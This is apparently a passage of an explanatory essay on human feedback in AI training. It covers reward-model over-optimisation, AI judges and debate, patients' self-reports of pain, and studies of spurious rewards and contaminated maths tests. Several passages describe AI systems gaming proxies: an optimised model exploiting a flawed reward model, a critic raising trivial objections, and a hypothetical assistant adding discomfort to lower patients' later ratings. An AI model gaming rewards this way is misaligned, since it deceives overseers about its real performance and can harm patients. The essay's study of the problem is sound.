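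They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become, averaged over the new model's responses. Best-of-*n* sampling has a KL of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 when *n* is 1,000 and 10 when *n* is 60,000.

The proxy score kept rising as optimisation went on. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. With *d* standing for the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

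best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the score improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, numbers chosen only for illustration. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it is 1.25 above its starting point. This value of *d* corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. At *d* = 5, the gold score is back at its starting point, although the proxy score would still show improvement.

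Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting point worked no better than stopping early.

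Gao and colleagues discuss several mechanisms, the simplest of which is noise, but well-behaved noise can't explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy score is the gold score plus an unrelated error that varies just as much, then on average only half of any gain in the proxy is real, but the gold score still rises.

They attribute the decline mainly to cases unlike those the proxy learned from. In ordinary data, longer answers may be better, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at which point extra length no longer helps. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer doesn't improve it.

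This bears on a disagreement in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. One participant argues that a reward model can safely be a little off if it isn't wildly wrong anywhere. The other objects that he once set a goal of reading more pages a day and ended up reading lighter books, without ever being in an unfamiliar situation. The results of Gao and colleagues fit both points. Small errors in the proxy can waste much of the optimisation effort, but the outcome gets worse than it was before optimisation only if the proxy is badly wrong in places that optimisation can reach.

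Fresh judgements help because people can score the new kinds of response that the old data lacked. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the choices at the start of training. One agent playing the tennis game Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln *k* to the gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

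Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is the gold model. They measured the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. All the problems described above, from the hidden error messages to the flattery, would add to the gap they measured. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

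### What changed after 2022

Some developers now skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but this doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model and found that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Correcting for response length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

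Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

The argument treats the true qualities of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve. The best of a large number *m* of draws exceeds the average by about √(2 ln *m*) times the spread. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, so the most a developer can do, however she uses the data, is find the best relevant response among those. A separate argument shows that moving a distance *K* from the starting model cannot gain more than √(2*K*) times the spread.

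The smaller of ln *M* and *K* sets the limit. A developer with ten times as much data can therefore use only about 2.3 more units of KL before she risks over-optimising. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In the main experiment, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for a formula using plain ln *M* and 80% for one using √*M*. In tests on the larger proxies, √(ln *M*) did better than ln *M*, but the two were indistinguishable for the smallest proxy. The results are good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

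The researchers also added data through new prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of more judgements from that of more varied prompts. They found the best stopping point using the gold score, which developers who rely on people can only estimate.

The trend also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. This is reassuring about careless judges, but not about judges who reliably prefer confident answers, because more of their comparisons would only train the reward model to match that preference more precisely.

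### Written criteria and comments

A choice between responses doesn't record why the person made it. People may have preferred a response for its jokes or for its accuracy, and a reward model can't tell which from the choice alone. Wang and colleagues used paragraphs in which people had explained what was good or bad about a response. A language model extracted yes-or-no criteria from these explanations, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "includes inline comments: no", and had to quote the passage that supported each one. The reward model was then trained to predict whether a response meets a given criterion.

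A yes-or-no answer has a fixed meaning, which comparison scores lack, and users can choose which criteria matter to them. On two standard tests of reward models, the method did better than a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data. Three volunteers checked a sample of the extraction by hand, and the majority agreed with it in 89% of cases.

To make the method precise, Wang and colleagues kept a criterion only if everyone who had commented on the response had mentioned something similar, which left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million. If only one of three reviewers notices that a recommended drug is unsafe for people with kidney disease, this filter removes her remark. A model trained on written criteria can also satisfy all of them and still fail in a way nobody thought to write down.

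Comments can also go straight to the model during training. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate people in conversations, role play and similar tasks. An AI judge scored each attempt and explained what to improve, and the model was given the explanation and tried again. GRPO then compared the first and second attempts in a single group. If the second attempts scored higher, the model became more likely to respond that way without the comment.

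Across ten tasks, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.73, compared with 0.68 for training on scores alone. The comments helped most on some tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and on imitating particular people, and made results slightly worse on two tasks. An explanation can carry much more information than a score, but another language model wrote the explanations here, so their advice about human behaviour was only as good as what that model had learned.

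### AI judges, critics and debaters

Yang and colleagues describe many systems in which a language model does the judging. The model can apply a checklist to thousands of responses, look for evidence behind each claim and give partial credit. One system that trains agents to use computers makes its judge harder to fool by showing it screenshots of what the agent did but not the agent's own statement that it succeeded. The agent gets its reward only if the judge rates the attempt a success every time it is asked. Asking repeatedly protects against random errors but does much less against a mistake the judge makes consistently.

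An AI judge can be useful even if it has no more information than the assistant. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so the judge may extract information that the assistant had but failed to use. Some developers even let a model judge its own responses. But neither kind of judge can supply information that is absent from its training, its instructions and the response it is judging.

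AI can also help a human judge instead of replacing her. Suppose an assistant summarises a 40-page medical record and leaves out an allergic reaction noted on page 31. A doctor with three minutes to check the summary will probably miss the omission. If a second model points it out and gives the page number, she can confirm it in seconds. Such *critiques* work when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. They work less well when the flaw is spread over the whole document. A critic rewarded for every objection the doctor accepts may also learn to raise plausible but trivial ones.

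In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who won. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. That seems likely when a debater can point to a line in the record. It is less clear when the argument requires expertise the judge lacks, since she may then side with the more fluent speaker, as judges did with convincing wrong answers.

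### Which human inputs remain

Each of these methods requires less from people. Yang and colleagues rank them, together with rewards from checkable outcomes, on a ladder of supervision sources from L0 to L4, according to what people must keep supplying during training.

| Level | Where the reward comes from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer, choice or judgement for each case | A new judgement or answer for every new case |
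| L1 | A reward model, checklist or AI judge that reuses human standards | The preferences and criteria behind the standards, and the tasks |
| L2 | The model's own confidence, agreement among its answers, existing references, or results in an environment | Most of the tasks and environments |
| L3 | Similar signals, on tasks and environments that the system generates or selects | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions |
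| L4 | Rewards, tasks and the model itself, all adapting to one another | Overall intent, safety constraints and independent oversight |

In RLHF, people's choices belong to L0 and the reward model that reuses them belongs to L1. Mathematics problems with stored answers also belong to L0, since each new problem needs a new answer. L4 is an idealised loop that no training method has to reach.

Yang and colleagues stress that a higher level on the ladder doesn't mean a more capable or reliable system, and each step brings its own errors. At L2, a model that rewards agreement among its own answers can reinforce a shared mistake. At L3, it may invent practice cases that are impossible or too easy. At L4, the model, its tasks and its judge may all adapt to one another, so that scores keep rising while performance by any outside standard stays flat or falls. Only people, or measurements that the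 loop doesn't control, could reveal this.

For the pain-relief assistant, clinicians compare pairs of recommendations at L0, and a reward model imitates their judgements at L1. At L2, the reward could come from the result of the treatment. The result that matters is whether the patient's pain eased, but no instrument on the ward records that directly, so somebody would still have to ask her.

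## Human experience as a source of evidence

A patient who tells a nurse how much her hip hurts is giving a *self-report*, a statement about a state she is in. If ten other people say that an operation like hers shouldn't still hurt after a week, that is very weak evidence that her hip doesn't hurt. A clinician who compares two treatment plans, by contrast, is judging something that other people can examine too, so a colleague can overrule her by pointing to an allergy in the record.

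Judgements and self-reports also go wrong for different reasons. Someone comparing two doses needs to know pharmacology, and a well-written plan may convince her that a bad dose is safe. A patient can report that her hip hurts without medical training. If a doctor's confidence eases the pain, her report that it has eased is still correct.

The same person can judge a chatbot's reply and report how it affected her, and answers to a careless question mix the two. A thumbs-up may mean that the user thinks the reply is correct or that it made her feel better. Developers who want to know whether an assistant relieves pain need to ask users about their pain rather than about the assistant.

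### What patients' reports revealed in knee X-rays

Self-reports can teach a system more about an image, even after experts have examined it. In a 2021 article in Nature Medicine, Emma Pierson and colleagues studied 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of developing it. Their data contained 36,369 observations, each pairing an X-ray with a pain score for one knee at one visit. The score came from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the leg, and ran from 0 for the worst pain to 100 for none.

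Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Their knees might have been more damaged, or something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, might have made similar damage hurt more. Earlier research had pointed to causes outside the knee, because most of the gap remained when researchers compared patients with the same X-ray grade. But radiologists assign that grade on a scale from 0 to 4 that was developed decades ago in white British populations and could have missed some sources of pain.

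Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the patients' pain scores from the X-rays. Pain was the main target, but they also had the network predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. They trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from the other 1,295. They then calculated how much of each gap in pain disappeared when they compared patients with the same severity, measured either by the radiologists' grade or by the network's prediction.

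| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The estimate of 43% is uncertain (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%), but the X-rays apparently contained signs of painful damage that the standard grade left out. Training a network only to reproduce that grade would not have taught it to detect those signs, however accurately it predicted the grade.

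The network might instead have learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients. But it also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it must have learned something else. A second experiment is more convincing because its network was trained without any Black patients and so could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. Its predictions still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much, so it also mattered whose reports were used for training.

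Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose X-rays the network scored one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. If doctors used the network's measure in place of the grade to decide who might be eligible for knee surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery, and the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network was using.

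The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the grade, so most of the variation remained unexplained. The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* quotes Kelli Allen, who studies racial differences in arthritis pain and took no part in the work, as saying that X-rays "are never going to map on perfectly with the pain experience". Patients' reports let the network extract information that was already in the images, but doctors still have to ask a patient how much a particular knee hurts.

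### What a face gives away

Companies already sell software that they claim can read emotions from video, so a camera pointed at the patient's face might seem a better substitute for asking. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

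A scowl would be diagnostic of anger only if people scowled reliably when angry and seldom at other times. Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for either expression to be diagnostic. Expressions also vary between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes Lisa Feldman Barrett's estimate that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. They also scowl when confused or concentrating.

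Suppose a camera records a woman at 200 moments, and she is angry in 20 of them. If she scowls in 25% of the angry moments and 10% of the others, the camera will record 5 scowls when she is angry and 18 when she is not. Software that recognised every scowl and labelled it anger would be wrong about 18 of the 23 scowls, or 78%.

Even professional actors vary in how they express emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that evoked 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with moderately reliable and specific facial movements. Viewers also interpreted the same face differently when they knew the scenario.

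Other researchers are more optimistic about inferring emotion from expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos. Viewers' average expressions predicted their average experience of each video very accurately, and facial movements largely had the same meaning across cultures. But individuals varied a great deal. This is compatible with Barrett's conclusion, because differences between individuals partly cancel out in an average. A film studio could use such a method to find out which scene frightens audiences, but it would be less reliable for a nurse trying to judge how one patient feels.

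Faces may also reveal some aspects of a feeling more clearly than others. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes studies in which people from different cultures, free to choose their own labels for a face, agreed only on how pleasant and how intense the feeling was. It suggests that sensitive cameras and better statistical methods might pick up more than the human eye. They might, but developers would still need someone to tell them what the filmed people were feeling. Software trained on observers' labels would learn what observers believe about faces, while using labels from the filmed people would make it depend on self-report.

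The review shows that people can be very confident about reading faces with little evidence that they are right. Pain was not among the six emotions, so the review does not show how well a grimace indicates pain.

### How memory changes a report

Self-reports also have faults, many of which depend on when people give them. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having stones broken up by lithotripsy. Shadmehr (2013) recounts that patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and judged their total pain an hour afterwards. The colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 67 minutes.

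*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports a correlation of only 0.03 between the length of a colonoscopy and the patient's overall rating of it. This is surprising because a longer procedure would be expected to involve more pain in total and to be remembered as worse. The rating was much more closely related to the average of the pain at the worst moment and at the end, with a correlation of 0.67. Psychologists call this pattern the *peak-end rule*.

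Suppose one patient gives ten pain ratings, nine of 4 and a final one of 8. Another gives twenty, first an 8, then eighteen 4s and finally a 2. The ratings total 44 for the short procedure and 82 for the long one. The peak-end rule gives the short procedure (8 + 8)/2 = 8 and the long one (8 + 2)/2 = 5, so it predicts that the patient with far less total pain will remember a worse experience.

These memories were fairly stable. Shadmehr notes that colonoscopy patients gave the same average rating when asked again six months later, and their individual ratings correlated at 0.77 with the earlier ones. Lithotripsy patients remembered about 15% more pain after a year than after an hour, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.54. A report can therefore stay the same for months and still be a poor measure of how much pain there was.

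A later trial, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), tested the effect by changing how the procedure ended. Doctors treated 682 patients and, for a randomly chosen half, left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. These patients rated the pain of the last few minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group. They also remembered the whole procedure as less painful, rating it 4.4 instead of 4.9, even though it had included extra discomfort.

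The trial also suggests that the peak-end rule is too simple. Average pain during the procedure correlated more strongly with the later rating (0.56) than did pain at the worst moment (0.44) or at the end (0.33). Duration again had only a weak correlation (0.10). The later ratings therefore carried information about how intense the pain had been, but little about how long it lasted.

An assistant that controlled the procedure and was rewarded for patients' ratings an hour later could learn to add a few mildly unpleasant minutes at the end. That would be a mistake if the target is the pain patients go through, because the extra minutes add to it. But if the target is patients' willingness to come back for a test that might save their lives, how they remember the procedure matters in its own right. In the trial, 45% of those who ranked colonoscopy as the worst of several unpleasant experiences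 returned for another within about five years, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. The effect of the added minutes was less certain. Of the patients who received them, 53% returned, compared with 48% of the others, and the difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical histories.

Asking during the experience avoids most memory errors. The assistant could add up ratings taken every few minutes to get a total that reflects duration, if the patient uses the scale consistently and is awake to answer. It would still need to ask her later whether she could face the treatment again.

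### Wording, adaptation and incentives

A patient asked "How painful was your colonoscopy?" may reasonably describe the worst moment, because people usually mean that by the question. The wording could therefore explain part of the neglect of duration. Kahneman and colleagues describe a test of this with short films, some pleasant and some unpleasant, each in two versions lasting about 45 seconds and about two minutes. When viewers rated their overall pleasure or discomfort, duration made almost no difference. In a second experiment, viewers ranked clips to help choose which to include on a videotape, and for the unpleasant clips they were told to minimise the total unpleasantness for future audiences. Duration still made no difference to their rankings, so the original wording cannot be the whole explanation.

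Numerical pain ratings are also hard to interpret. A scale from "no pain" to "worst imaginable pain" depends on what a person can imagine, so someone who has passed a kidney stone may rate a broken wrist 5 where someone else rates it 9. Changes in one patient's ratings are usually easier to interpret than differences between patients, but a patient's use of the scale can also change.

Adaptation makes changes in people's ratings hard to interpret. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a person who puts each hand in a pail of warm water, one warmer than the other. Eventually neither hand feels hot or cold, and she correctly reports that they feel the same, although a thermometer would show a difference. When a patient who has lived with back pain for three years lowers her rating from 7 to 4, she may likewise feel less pain, or the pain may be the same and 7 may now mean something worse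 to her. The rating alone can't distinguish these cases, but asking her what she can do now that she couldn't before may help.

Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* that when people predict their own experience, they underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. A healthy person's forecast of life after losing a leg is therefore poor evidence of what such a life is like. It is closer to a judgement than to a self-report, because she is not in the state she describes.

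People may also have reasons to give an answer they know is wrong. A patient who wants to go home may report a 3, and one who fears that the nurse will withhold morphine may report an 8. The knee patients answered a research questionnaire, which gave them less reason to exaggerate than a form that decides who gets surgery. Once a measure has been learned from such answers, a patient cannot change her score by overstating her pain, because the score is computed from her X-ray. But if the assistant's reward comes from the patients it treats, both may have an incentive to distort the answer, the patients to get the drug they want and the assistant to get a lower number.

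### An argument that AI will keep needing people

Despite these faults, people's reports seem to contain something that no other source supplies. This suggests an argument that AI systems will keep needing people, however capable they become. It has five premises:

1. There are facts about what people experience.
2. Existing text and sensor readings do not settle all of these facts.
3. An AI system cannot infer the unsettled ones from what it already has.
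4. Some tasks depend on them.
5. People can communicate them to the system.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that there are measurable facts about experience, even though nobody can inspect another person's pain. They point out that loudness and warmth are just as private, yet scientists have studied for decades how they depend on physical stimuli. Those relations are orderly and similar from person to person, as are the ones for electric shocks and sugar solutions. In the colonoscopy study, physicians' ratings of each patient's overall discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patient's own, which suggests that both ratings reflected something real.

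That reply supports the claim that there are facts such as "it hurts more than it did an hour ago", but it doesn't show that every question about experience has a definite answer. There may be no fact about whether a pain is a 6 or a 7. "How bad was it overall?" has no single answer until somebody decides whether to add up the pain at each moment or to go by memory. The argument depends only on there being some definite facts about experience, and a patient's relief when a cramp stops is a good candidate.

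### What Mary learns

The claim that text and sensors do not settle every fact about experience resembles an argument that the philosopher Frank Jackson made with a thought experiment in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. Jackson argued that she learns what it is like to see red, so the physical facts cannot be all the facts.

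Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains an ability rather than a fact. She can now recognise red by sight, imagine it and remember it, much as someone who has read every book about cycling gains an ability when she learns to ride. Critics, including Michael Tye, point out that someone looking at a particular shade of red can know what it is like even if she couldn't pick it out from similar shades an hour later, so she seems to have the knowledge without the ability.

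An AI developer can leave this dispute open, because no hospital has Mary's complete physical knowledge of the brains of the people she studies. The pain-relief assistant has some notes, a pulse and perhaps an X-ray, which leave much uncertainty about how much a patient hurts. The premise is therefore true in practice even if Jackson was wrong about the physical facts.

The thought experiment also supports the argument less than it first appears to. Mary's friends could have described red to her through the door for years without giving her what she got from seeing it. Whether she gained a fact or an ability, people don't seem able to pass it on in words. If AI systems lack the same thing, asking people more questions will not supply it. People can tell Mary which experience they are having, but she could work that out without asking, given a complete scan of their brains and a theory of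 which brain states go with which experiences. Scientists would have to build that theory by comparing scans with what people say, but once it was reliable they could ask much less often.

### Predicting what people will answer

Records that don't settle how a person feels may still support a good guess. Language models already predict average human ratings of colours and sounds well, and two recent projects tested predictions of how people behave and answer questions. In Nature in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented *Centaur*, a language model they had trained further on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well on some tasks that differed from those in its training data.

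In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported an attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer a large social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the researchers describe the simulations as 85% as accurate as the people themselves (0.69 divided by 0.81). That ratio was about 71% when the model received only demographic details such as age and sex.

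These results show that a system can sometimes infer how people will respond. For a stable opinion, a prediction might even be better than asking once, because a single answer can reflect a passing mood or a misread question. But the systems learned from people. Centaur needed millions of human choices, and the simulations were much more accurate when they were based on a two-hour interview with each person than when they were based on demographic details. That difference is a fairly direct measure of how much people's own accounts added.

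Both projects also predicted choices and survey answers, which do not always reflect what people experience. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps every time, but forgets the shock by the next morning and uses both toasters equally often. Even a perfect prediction of his choices would not reveal which toaster hurts him. People with ordinary memories can also make choices that do not match their experience. Shadmehr describes an experiment in which 32 volunteers held one hand in cold water for 60 seconds and the other for 90, with the water slightly warmer in the last 30. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it involved more discomfort in total.

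Someone watching a patient can infer a fair amount about the patient's discomfort. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer in the room estimated the discomfort every minute, and the patient gave no ratings until afterwards. The average of the observer's peak and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patient's later evaluation. That is a strong correlation, but it accounts for only about half of the variation between patients. A system with better sensors than the observer's eyes might do better.

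The premise is therefore too strong. A system can infer some experiences well, others roughly and a few hardly at all, and this mix will change as systems improve. A narrower version of the premise still holds for particular people at particular times. For example, a model may predict how patients usually respond to a drug without being able to tell whether it helped this patient tonight.

### Which tasks need an answer

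Many tasks, such as proving a theorem or building a bridge that holds, can be judged without considering anyone's experience. Relieving pain, cooking, comforting someone and designing a chair do depend on experience. But a task can depend on experience without requiring people to report theirs each time, and the information measure from earlier makes the difference clear.

The patient's answer about her pain added 0.53 bits when the notes left the odds even, but it would add only about 0.02 bits if she had taken a drug that works for 99% of patients like her. People's reports are therefore most informative when a treatment is new or when patients differ for reasons nobody has recorded. In routine cases, where reports add little, a developer might reasonably ask only a sample of patients, to notice if the drug stops working.

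Her answer reaches the assistant as a typed "7", a spoken word or the position of a slider, so it is not a third kind of data besides text and sensor readings. The assistant could have read the same "7" in old records, and a language model asked to play a patient could also write it. Her answer is informative because she was given a new drug and answered according to what changed or didn't change in her body. If the pain had eased, she would probably have written a different number. The simulated patient's number has no such connection with the drug.

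People add fresh responses to new situations. An archive of reports, however large, therefore loses some of its value as doctors introduce new drugs, people grow older and jokes go stale. A very good model of human responses may predict the effects of many of these changes without new reports, but its developers can't know whether it has done so correctly unless they compare its predictions with what people then report.

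This argument allows for ways of learning about human experience other than speech. A future scanner might measure pain more accurately than a patient can describe it, which would most help patients who cannot speak. The scanner would still be measuring a person in a new situation, so that person would remain the source of the information.

### Being useful and being asked

If the premises hold in this weaker form, they support the claim that a system meant to improve people's experience will sometimes do better if it learns from those people's responses. They don't show that developers will collect those responses, or that many people will be paid to supply them.

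An AI system needs evidence about people's experience only if its task depends on that experience and somebody wants the task done well. A hospital may find it cheaper to reward its AI assistant for short stays than to ask every patient how she feels. The assistant would then be worse at relieving pain, but the hospital might not notice, or might care more about freeing beds. A system with a goal unrelated to anyone's experience would do just as well if it ignored people altogether.

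Training may also require few people. Pierson and colleagues trained their network with reports from 2,877 patients, and a hospital could apply it to millions of X-rays without asking those patients anything else. Patients usually supply such reports as part of their care or as volunteers, and a developer can use a patient's pain score without giving her any say in what the system does with it.

Some reasons to ask people have nothing to do with missing information. Suppose an assistant could predict almost perfectly that a patient would feel better after a strong sedative. She might still refuse it because she wants to be awake when her daughter visits that afternoon. The decision is hers, so a doctor should ask her before giving the drug, even if the assistant could also have predicted her refusal.

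## How to show that a source adds information

A better score alone doesn't show that a source added information. Suppose a hospital trains the pain-relief assistant on patients' own reports, and the assistant gets better at predicting who is in pain. The reports may have supplied information that was missing from its other data. But the training may instead have helped the assistant work out something its notes already implied, use knowledge it already had, or just give its answers in the form the test expects.

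### Matched training

The basic experiment is to train two copies of the same model, one with the source and one without, and keep everything else equal, including the amount of data and computation. If one copy trains on 10,000 notes and the other on the same notes plus 5,000 pain reports, the second copy gets 50% more examples, and 5,000 extra notes might have helped it just as much. The copy without reports should therefore train on 15,000 notes.

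Another control gives both copies the same 5,000 reports but, for one copy, attaches each report to a patient picked at random. Both copies then train on the same words, numbers and rating scale, and the only difference is whether each report belongs to the patient it is attached to. The experiment with one child's video used this control, and the network trained on shuffled pairs did little better than chance.

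Differences in software can also distort a comparison. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps the model, training code and computing resources the same wherever the methods allow, so that mainly the supervision varies. They report that some versions with only 10% of the labels beat a reference version that had all of them. This suggests that evidence from the models' own answers could replace most of the other labels. It doesn't show that those labels were worthless, because the versions with fewer labels also used other techniques to choose and filter their data.

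The starting score has to be fair too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a good prompt. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, one odd prompt raised the mathematics score of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% over the default prompt, without further training.

A fair matched comparison shows that the source made a difference to this model, but not why. A pain report, for example, can help by supplying a new fact or by getting the model to use one it already had.

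### Rewards that carry no information

Researchers can test for the second possibility by training on a signal that cannot contain the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved about 49% of them before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
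|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about whether an answer is right, so the 21.4 points must have come from somewhere else. A researcher who had tried only correct answers might have credited them with all 29.1 points.

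The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the random and wrong rewards, or got worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards based on correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might have strengthened. Before training, the model wrote computer code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. After training on random or wrong rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. This rise can explain only part of the gain in the model's score. If both accuracies had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have raised the score by about 8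 points, and using it in all of them by less than 12. The model must therefore also have become more accurate when it used code, when it didn't, or both.

Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, so it is also puzzling that they strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues point to the safeguard in GRPO that limits how far a word's probability can change in one update. When random rewards push a probability past the limit in either direction, the safeguard tends to bring it back. Suppose the limit is 20%. A word with a probability of 0.5 can pass it in both directions, at 0.4 and 0.6. A word with a probability of 0.85 can fall past the limit but can't rise past it, because 20% more would be 1.02. The safeguard therefore pushes likely words up on average, which strengthens whatever the model already tended to do.

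In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this effect is too small to improve performance directly. They argue that random rewards do less harm to stronger models because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. They report similar gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another model family. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made models worse.

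### The dispute over contaminated tests

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the MATH-500 test before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60% of each problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of all the problems correctly without seeing the full question. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

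The researchers then wrote a program that generates random new arithmetic problems, so that no model could have memorised them. Correct rewards improved Qwen's performance steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. Wu and colleagues conclude that on MATH-500 the random rewards merely led the model to recall answers it had memorised. They also found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained model's score, and much of the apparent gain came from learning to handle that format.

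*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this kind of recall inside Qwen models. In its tests, it counts a question as leaked if a model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

Memory cannot explain all the gains from random rewards, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated arithmetic problems, and some of their models improved a lot with random rewards. They tested published copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. A copy from the end of its general training solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3. The next copy, trained on a further five billion tokens from a more selective mixture of text, started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average.

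The gain was inconsistent. Four of the eight runs produced most of it, and the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve copies from this later stage. But where there was a gain, memorized leaked answers can't explain it.

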